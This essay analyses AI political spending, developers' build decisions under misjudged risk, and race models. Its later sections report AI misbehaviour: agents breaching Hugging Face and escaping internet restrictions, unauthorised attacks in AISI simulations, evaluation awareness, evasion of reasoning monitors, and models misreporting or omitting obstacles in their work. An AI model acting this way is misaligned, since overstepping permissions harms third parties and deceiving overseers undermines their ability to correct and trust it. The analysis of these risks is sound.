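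The final recipients of campaign money can be harder to identify. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) covers a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center against American Mission and Think Big. The Center alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day, and so concealed which companies made the adverts.

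### Spending by groups that want more regulation

Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and, like Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs: one that supports Democrats, one that supports Republicans and one that works with both. In June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The group has described its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though Transformer notes that its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, a technology company worth $380 billion.

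Sources disagree about what the first gift was for. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes it as money for candidates. Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action cannot use them to influence any election. The totals are consistent with Anthropic's account, since other donors had provided about $60 million by the end of June, close to the $63 million that the network says it spent on the midterms. However, a gift reserved for education can still free other money for elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million.

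Some hidden sponsors have worked against the industry. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert foreign operation that tried to amplify Americans' worries about the energy use and local effects of data centres. OpenAI would benefit if people thought opposition to data centres came from abroad, but it reported that the concerns already existed and that it found no evidence of the operation spreading meaningfully beyond its own activity. The operation therefore does not explain the rise in opposition that Annenberg's surveys recorded.

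### False messages, hidden sponsors and selfish motives

Complaints about these campaigns often conflate three faults: a message is false, its sponsor is hidden, or somebody chose a true message because it is profitable. Any of these can occur without the others, as some invented examples show. An advert claiming that a bill would ban all AI research, when it would not, is false even if it names its sponsor. A mother who is secretly paid to say that a chatbot helps her plan meals may be telling the truth, but her followers do not know to discount her enthusiasm. A chipmaker that publishes accurate figures on the benefits of exports under its own name, but leaves out the risks, is at fault only for choosing its message for profit.

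Correcting the false advert and naming who made the secret payment would address those two cases, but neither step would help readers of the chipmaker's figures, who need the facts the company left out. WIRED, Model Republic and Bellingcat mostly uncovered who paid, which is a reason to demand disclosure but does not show that the messages were wrong.

Baum defines politicised scepticism by the speaker's purpose alone, so the term covers both true and false statements. Calling a sceptic's argument politicised therefore describes the sceptic's motive and does not refute the argument.

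### Whether fear is marketing

The opposite charge is that AI companies exaggerate the danger, either to make their products sound powerful or to influence regulation. Baum anticipated something similar in 2018, when he suggested that a company might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

In a post quoted by 404 Media, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of an "agenda" to bring in AI regulation through Democratic states such as California. Part of this is accurate, and Anthropic has been open about it. The company opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and it backed SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies with revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols. That threshold includes Anthropic and exempts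 small start-ups, which counts against the suspicion that the company wanted a law to keep small competitors out. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large rivals if it already does what the law requires and they do not.

Wanting regulation does not show that the stated reasons for it are false. To explain its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic (2026) cited criminals who already use AI to automate cyberattacks and the possibility that powerful systems will act against their users' intentions. The July breach of Hugging Face is an example of the second danger, and it happened at a rival company. Amodei published a statement after Sacks's attack, but 404 Media notes that the statement did not mention the quarrel and interprets it as an attempt to calm investors.

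The version about sales is harder to test. Some business customers could plausibly be impressed by a model whose maker calls it dangerous, but public fear seems to have hurt the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate power, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centres and to systems that, by the companies' own account, might "kill us all". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in an exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. These results count against the idea that the warnings were marketing, but don't rule it out, because companies sometimes run campaigns that backfire.

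Financial stakes in AI do not predict very well what people in the industry say about risk. Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic all have large stakes, but the first two fund a network that supports lighter rules, while Anthropic funds one that supports stricter rules. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Her explanation fits the donations, but the two sides may still disagree sincerely, since people who worry more about safety may have chosen to work at Anthropic.

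Better evidence would be a record of what a company's staff say in private. Baum cites ExxonMobil, whose own scientists confirmed climate change while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. For AI, this would mean documents showing that a company's researchers thought the risk was negligible while its executives warned the public. Sacks's post includes no such evidence. A company's desire to sell its products also cannot explain every warning. I. J. Good raised the problem of keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control in 1965, when no company had such a machine to sell, and most of the researchers behind AI Impacts' extinction estimates do not run AI companies.

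A motive should change how much weight a reader gives to someone's word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a new AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Its maker profits from fear, and would issue a warning 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were not. The company's warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. A warning from an independent evaluator who would warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones should raise it to 50%. A strong motive can therefore make a warning very weak evidence of danger, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety, so the reader's estimate should not fall below 10%. The same reasoning applies to a company that would call its system safe whatever its tests found.

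### Whether the campaigns changed beliefs or votes

The investigators and reporters who followed these campaigns counted money, posts, views, sign-ups and election wins, none of which measures a change in anyone's beliefs or vote. NDTV Profit's midterm figures show how easily a count of wins can mislead.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
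| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (two races undecided) | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often, but many of them were in safe seats. A group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

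The largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The attacks may have caused his defeat, Public First's money may have narrowed it, or neither side's adverts may have made much difference. To find out, researchers would have to show the adverts to randomly chosen voters or run them in randomly chosen areas.

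Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. Candidates the group backed did not always agree with its funders. It spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who supported state AI regulations that the funders oppose. McAdams, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

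Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded to the results by noting that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents of a bill therefore need far fewer allies than its supporters do, so the group could block regulation without changing public opinion.

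## How misjudging danger affects a developer's decision to build

Where no law settles the matter, a developer decides whether to build or release an AI system based partly on how dangerous it believes the system is. This belief can be wrong even if nobody has lied to the developer. When several developers could build the same system, the most optimistic one may determine whether it gets built.

### A rule for one developer

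Suppose a developer builds a system if its expected benefit, B, is greater than the probability of a disaster, p, multiplied by the harm that disaster would cause, C. The project's net value, V, is B − p × C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefit (B) is worth 10 units, a disaster would do 300 units of harm (C), and the probability of disaster is 2%. The expected harm is 6, so the net value V is +4 and the developer should build. If the probability rises to 5%, the expected harm becomes 15 and V falls to −5, so the developer should not build. The break-even probability is B divided by C, or about 3.3%. A mistake about any of the three quantities can reverse the choice.

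| True situation | False belief | Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, so V = −5 | p is 2% | Builds | 5 |
| p = 5%, so V = −5 | C is 100 | Builds | 5 |
| p = 5%, so V = −5 | B is 20 | Builds | 5 |
| p = 2%, so V = +4 | p is 5% | Does not build | 4 |

In the last row, the developer mistakenly gives up something beneficial. Baum points out that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, and preventing them would be part of B.

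Many false beliefs about the danger don't affect the decision to build, because correcting a belief changes the decision only if it moves the developer's estimate across the break-even point. If that point is above 2%, a developer who puts the probability at 0.5% when it is really 2% is badly wrong, but would build with either estimate and would be right to.

A developer may also use a low figure for C because it counts only its own losses. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, but a disaster could cause other people far greater losses. Better information would not remove this conflict of interest.

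The rule is least helpful for extinction. If C is a million units and B is still 10, the break-even probability is 0.001%, and nobody can measure the danger that precisely. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting, which reduces the benefit but gives the developer time to learn more about p.

### Whether testing would reveal the danger

Developers learn about p mainly by testing. A successful test should reassure them less if a dangerous system would deceive its testers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, than if it would show its flaws early, as Goertzel expects. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* calls such an early failure a "sordid stumble".

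Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new system is dangerous, and that a safe system always passes the tests. If dangerous systems reveal their flaws, the tests might catch 90% of them, and a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1%. If dangerous systems can hide their flaws, the tests might catch only 10%, and a pass lowers the probability to about 9%. If building is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is below 3.3%, a developer who wrongly expects dangerous systems to reveal their flaws will build a system that it should not.

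Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows AI systems misbehaving in ways that people could detect. OpenAI's agents left a long record of their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and ordinary users noticed the hundreds of incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from October 2025 onwards. But researchers learn of such cases because somebody noticed them. A system that hid its behaviour successfully would not appear in any such collection, so even a long list of detected cases cannot show that misbehaviour is always detectable.

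Other findings make concealment more plausible. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's safety report on a model it released that September. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor released in November. The newer model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

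A treacherous turn would require these abilities, but having them does not amount to one. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. In the earlier report, OpenAI listed monitor evasion under "adversarial conditions", so such tests may measure a model's ability to evade a monitor more than its tendency to do so. Baum notes that both sides could be right about different systems. They could also both be right about different flaws in one system, if clumsy flaws show up in tests and others stay hidden.

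### When any of several developers can build

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined situations in which any member of a group can act alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one person who judged the idea too favourably was enough for rabbits to overrun the country.

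In the model, N developers each estimate V, and all care only about the common good. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They are independent, so one developer's error gives no information about another's.

A developer proceeds if its estimate is above zero and holds back if its error is less than −V. The probability that it holds back is Φ(−V/σ), where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The probability that all N developers hold back is Φ(−V/σ)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one proceeds is 1 − Φ(−V/σ)ᴺ.

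If a harmful project has a true value of V = −1 and developers' estimates of that value have a standard deviation of σ = 1, a single developer holds back with probability Φ(1) = 0.841 and proceeds 16% of the time. With five developers judging independently, the chance that all hold back is 0.841⁵, or 0.42. Somebody therefore builds the harmful system 58% of the time, even though each developer usually judges correctly and none is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

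| Developers' estimates of a project with V = −1 | A given developer proceeds | At least one of five proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, σ = 1 | 16% | 58% |
| The same, but every estimate is also 0.5 too high | 31% | 84% |
| Independent errors, σ = 0.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Partly shared errors (correlation of 0.5), σ = 1 | 16% | 41% |
| Identical errors, σ = 1 | 16% | 16% |

The second row shows the possible effect of every developer believing a false claim, such as that dangerous systems always show signs of danger. The third shows the effect of better information that reaches every developer. If only four of the five developers halve their errors, the chance that at least one developer proceeds is 23%, about twice as high as when all five improve.

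The formula does not cover the last two rows because it assumes independent errors. Real developers read much of the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated. Correlation makes it less likely that one developer will be much more optimistic than the rest, but it also makes their agreement less informative. If all five have made the same mistake, they will all proceed, and a developer that asks the others for a second opinion will get the same wrong answer.

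The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a step. If five reviewers each have a veto over a beneficial project with V = +1, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time.

Two of the model's assumptions don't fully fit AI companies. The first is that the project has the same value whoever carries it out, but a careful developer may build a safer system than a careless one. The second is that developers act only for the common good, but AI companies also want to make money, and a developer that gains privately from building will proceed on an even lower estimate of the common good.

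### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often, and they suggest several ways to do this.

Sharing evidence and reasoning would make developers' estimates of the danger more accurate, but people often still disagree after a full briefing, and sometimes the information is dangerous to spread. An AI company that explained why its new system was so capable could help others build one, and competition gives it another reason to withhold the explanation.

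A developer could instead correct its own estimate without consulting anyone. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than they think it is worth. Similarly, a developer should ask what its project would be worth if everybody else had considered it and declined. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the correction as P(V | win) = P(win | V) × P(V) / P(win), where V is the project's value and "win" means that this developer's estimate is the one that decides. A high estimate that decides the outcome is more likely to be an overestimate, so the corrected value is lower.

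In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, projects' true values (V) vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in developers' estimates. Two developers should then act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. For a harmful project with V = −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four developers proceeds from 50% to 9%. A good project with V = +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time, instead of almost always. If one of the four ignores the rule, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead rises to 21%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often do this calculation, since the value of a real project is rarely a simple number.

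The group could also decide by majority vote. Five developers would then approve the project with V = −1 only 3% of the time if their errors were independent, but 17% of the time if every estimate were also 0.5 too high. If their errors were identical, without that added bias, the figure would be 16%, the same as leaving the decision to one developer. Voting therefore protects against one developer's bad judgement much better than against misinformation that most of them believe.

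It is also difficult to choose who should vote on whether to build. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out a project because they judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. A vote among those who can build would leave them out. This is a serious problem for AI, because anybody who thinks AGI is too dangerous has a good reason not to start a company to build it. Laws can take the decision away from individual developers, but if only national laws apply, the most optimistic country may decide for the rest.

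In 1974 American microbiologists set a precedent for waiting when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists observed the moratorium for less than a year, until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. A longer halt in AI development, with billions of dollars at stake, would be harder to maintain.

An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted alone have usually done more good than harm. It relies on a concession in the paper by Bostrom and colleagues that following the principle throughout history might not have made things better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that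 people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. They offer no count of cases that would settle this. The objection is more persuasive for reversible steps, such as releasing a product that the company can later withdraw, than for a step that could end in extinction.

### Who informs the decision

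A developer's advisers can introduce errors into each of the three quantities. Safety teams run most of the tests and know the system best, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and they can miss problems they did not think to test for. In September 2026 OpenAI said it believed, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It may be right, but it was assessing its own safeguards.

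A board may know only what executives and safety staff choose to pass on. Investors share in the profits but can lose no more than they put in, so they have reason to give more weight to B than to C. Baum also includes university review boards and funders, who can stop a project or refuse to pay for it but need to understand the technology to do so wisely. Most respondents to Field's survey were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, which suggests that technical advisers may not know the relevant arguments either.

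Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a release. Those that tested GPT-6 Astra included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway.

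AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. A developer could therefore read too much or too little danger into the result. The model disobeyed its instructions, so the result has some meaning even in a simulation, but the 29.2% doesn't estimate how often the public product would attack anyone.

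### Risks that developers leave out

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines which dangers developers write about. It uses 461,181 model cards collected from Hugging Face in July 2024. A model card is a page where a developer describes a model and, ideally, what could go wrong with it. Only 14% of the cards had a section related to risk, and most of those sections were empty templates or referred to another card. 9,668 cards, about 2%, contained any real information about risks.

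The researchers used a language model to extract and categorize 37,401 developer mentions of risk. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 real incidents, mostly drawn from news reports. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' mentions but 27% of the incidents. Malicious use made up 4% of the developers' mentions, compared with 17% of the framework risks and 22% of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of the incidents.

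Under the decision rule, a developer who overlooks fraud leaves one kind of harm out of p × C. But the cards do not show that developers were unaware of fraud, since a developer may know about a risk and not write it down, especially if the form is optional. The percentages also include copied text, and because 96% of the risk sections exactly duplicated another card's, a few popular cards could heavily influence the totals. News reports are an uneven record too, since journalists may find a deepfake scam more interesting than a biased classifier.

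"AI pursuing its own goals" accounted for less than 1% of both the developers' mentions and the incidents. These figures are of little use for judging today's leading companies, because most of the cards described models far less capable than the agents of 2026, and the incident data ended in January 2025, well before the Hugging Face breach. Few such incidents were on record at the time, but we can't infer from that how likely they are now.

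### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, test results changed a developer's plans. OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, to handle complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September it said it would not do so. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

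Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. One improvement was that it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. B and p can therefore rise together, because a model that keeps trying is more useful and may also be more likely to get past a deliberate limit.

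The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the original report did not name them. Without the names and results, outsiders can't check how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the right passing standard.

The tests may not have been the only reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach, and on 25 September it had reported that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions five days earlier. Mint notes that the agent ran on a different model, so the incident was not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have made OpenAI more cautious. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by waiting. GPT-6 Astra was already available, so the delay only postponed the improvement over it.

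News outlets disagreed about whether the decision was final. Mint's headline described the release as paused, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, described it as cancelled. OpenAI never released that version, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

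The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still had a problem with honest reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and according to the summary quoted by thezvi, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Because that comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was more honest than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether OpenAI accepted in November a fault it had refused to accept in September.

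## How beliefs about rivals affect developers

A developer that would prefer to wait may still go ahead if it thinks a competitor is about to. The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every developer wants the same outcome, but in a race each developer also wants to win. Its choices therefore depend on how capable it thinks its rivals are and how bad it thinks their victory would be, and it can be wrong about both.

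### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

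A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ, the spread in ability between teams, is high, a weak team can gain little by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

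If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each sets its safety level s at μ/(en), which is 1 here. As far as each team can tell, it has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety would improve that chance too little to justify the danger. A wins, and there is no risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets s at x/(en − e + 1), which is half its capability in this case. Team A sets s at 0.6 and wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

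If both teams know both capabilities, A can set its safety level no higher than its lead divided by e, which is 0.2. B could abandon all precautions and score 1.0, so A has to keep its own score at 1.0 to stay in front. The chance of disaster is now 80%.

Knowing a rival's capability can also make a team safer. If B's capability were 0.1, A would know it was too far ahead to lose and could take every precaution, but if A knew only its own capability, it would still accept a 40% risk. The table uses the paper's formulas to average over all the capabilities the teams could have by chance.

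| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams in a race know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. If teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the leader takes such risks whenever the runner-up is close, however capable both are. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger.

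If enmity is low and capability matters little, the danger can be lower when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. The last row shows this, and Armstrong and colleagues explain it in the body of the paper. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too broad.

The model allows teams to be ignorant but not misinformed, though its formulas can also show the effects of false beliefs. If B's capability is really 0.1 and A believes it is 1.0, A cuts its safety to 0.2 and creates an 80% chance of disaster in a race it could have won safely. Underestimating a rival can be dangerous too. If B's capability is 1.0 and A believes it is 0.1, A takes every precaution and scores only 0.2. B expects a close race, abandons its precautions and wins, which makes disaster certain. If B had known about A's mistake, it could have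 won with a safety level of almost 0.8.

### When the best team can lose

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but limits it to two states and adds luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 30.

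In one model of an AI race, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In a plotted example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Luck changes the result because it reduces what a team can gain by being less cautious. Two evenly matched rivals each know that slightly less caution would win a race in which luck matters little. If luck matters more, the same reduction in caution improves their chances by only a few percentage points and still makes their own AI more dangerous, so they become careful. A state that knows it is far behind also has little reason to take that risk.

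The two papers are consistent, since the earlier one describes the extreme case in which m is infinite. Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify. Developers' beliefs about m also matter, because a developer who believes a claim that the smallest lead will decide everything has a reason to cut corners even if the claim is false.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents another model of the race to AGI, in which the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

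The basic versions of the two earlier models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any developer had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, the race became more dangerous, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

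### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before.

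In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which indicated that Germany was not close to making a bomb. German scientists had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

The Manhattan Project continued. One set of papers could have been incomplete, and Alsos kept searching until it found the German reactor and its scientists the following spring. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had also agreed, two months before the Strasbourg discovery, that they might use the bomb against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

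Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate how a race can lead people to put speed before safety. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, though some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. That uncertainty may explain the preference in the early years, but it can't explain the test, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

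Another of their examples shows more clearly how an error can keep affecting decisions after it is corrected. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had four, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

The comparison with AI has limits. The United States was fighting Germany and could not negotiate with it over the bomb, whereas today's AI companies and their governments can at least talk to one another. Captured papers could show that Germany had no bomb, but no document could show that a rival will not build superintelligence later. A bomb is dangerous mainly when somebody decides to use it, while people who worry about advanced AI fear it might act against its makers' wishes. AI also brings in revenue, which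 would give companies a reason to continue even if every rival stopped.

### Google DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, made public many of the founders' early emails. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had by then owned DeepMind for more than a year. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI launched that December.

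Musk's fear of DeepMind grew after OpenAI's launch. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He wanted OpenAI to do whatever it took to hire the best researchers. By September 2017 some of his co-founders were worried about Musk too. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that they shared his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk the power to create one.

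These emails are good evidence that fear of a rival shaped OpenAI, but they are less useful for judging whether that fear was justified. DeepMind did have a lead, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Musk's claim about DeepMind's philosophy was about what it would do with an AGI it did not have, and the emails contain no proof of it. The emails also come from a dispute in which each side chose documents that helped its case.

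In terms of the race model, Musk's belief was about e, and OpenAI's founders responded to it by increasing n. Adding a team makes the race more dangerous unless that team is more careful than the others, and the founders presumably expected theirs to be. The number of competitors continued to grow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace later left to found Anthropic.

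### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

On 26 December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3, with a technical report that put its training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covered the full training run that produced the finished model. It excluded earlier research and experiments, as the report stated, and also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, later estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, which could be used for much more than one model.

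The figure attracted little public attention until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, on 20 January 2025. Many news reports then gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, or compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. That comparison sets the cost of one training run against the cost of buildings and equipment that will serve many models. Dario Amodei made a closer comparison that month, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that standard DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, an impressive saving but far less than a thousandfold. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, so he was hardly neutral.

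DeepSeek's figure was therefore accurate for what it covered, and the misinformation came from people who applied it to something else. The effects of that misinformation are hard to separate from those of R1 itself. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Investors seem to have feared that AI would need fewer chips than expected. But the cost had been public for a month, so R1's performance and the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app must have contributed.

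The clearest response from a developer came the same day, when Altman praised what R1 could do "for the price" and announced that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. It is unclear which releases he meant. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January that it would arrive in a couple of weeks. His post is also not evidence that OpenAI shortened any safety tests. Meta and Microsoft kept to their plans to spend heavily on data centres.

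President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek's R1 came out, as Transformer notes. The decision therefore cannot have been a reaction to the panic that followed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, but there is no sign that R1 was a cause of the decision.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

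Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance through AI began as fiction and in important respects still is. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He says the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

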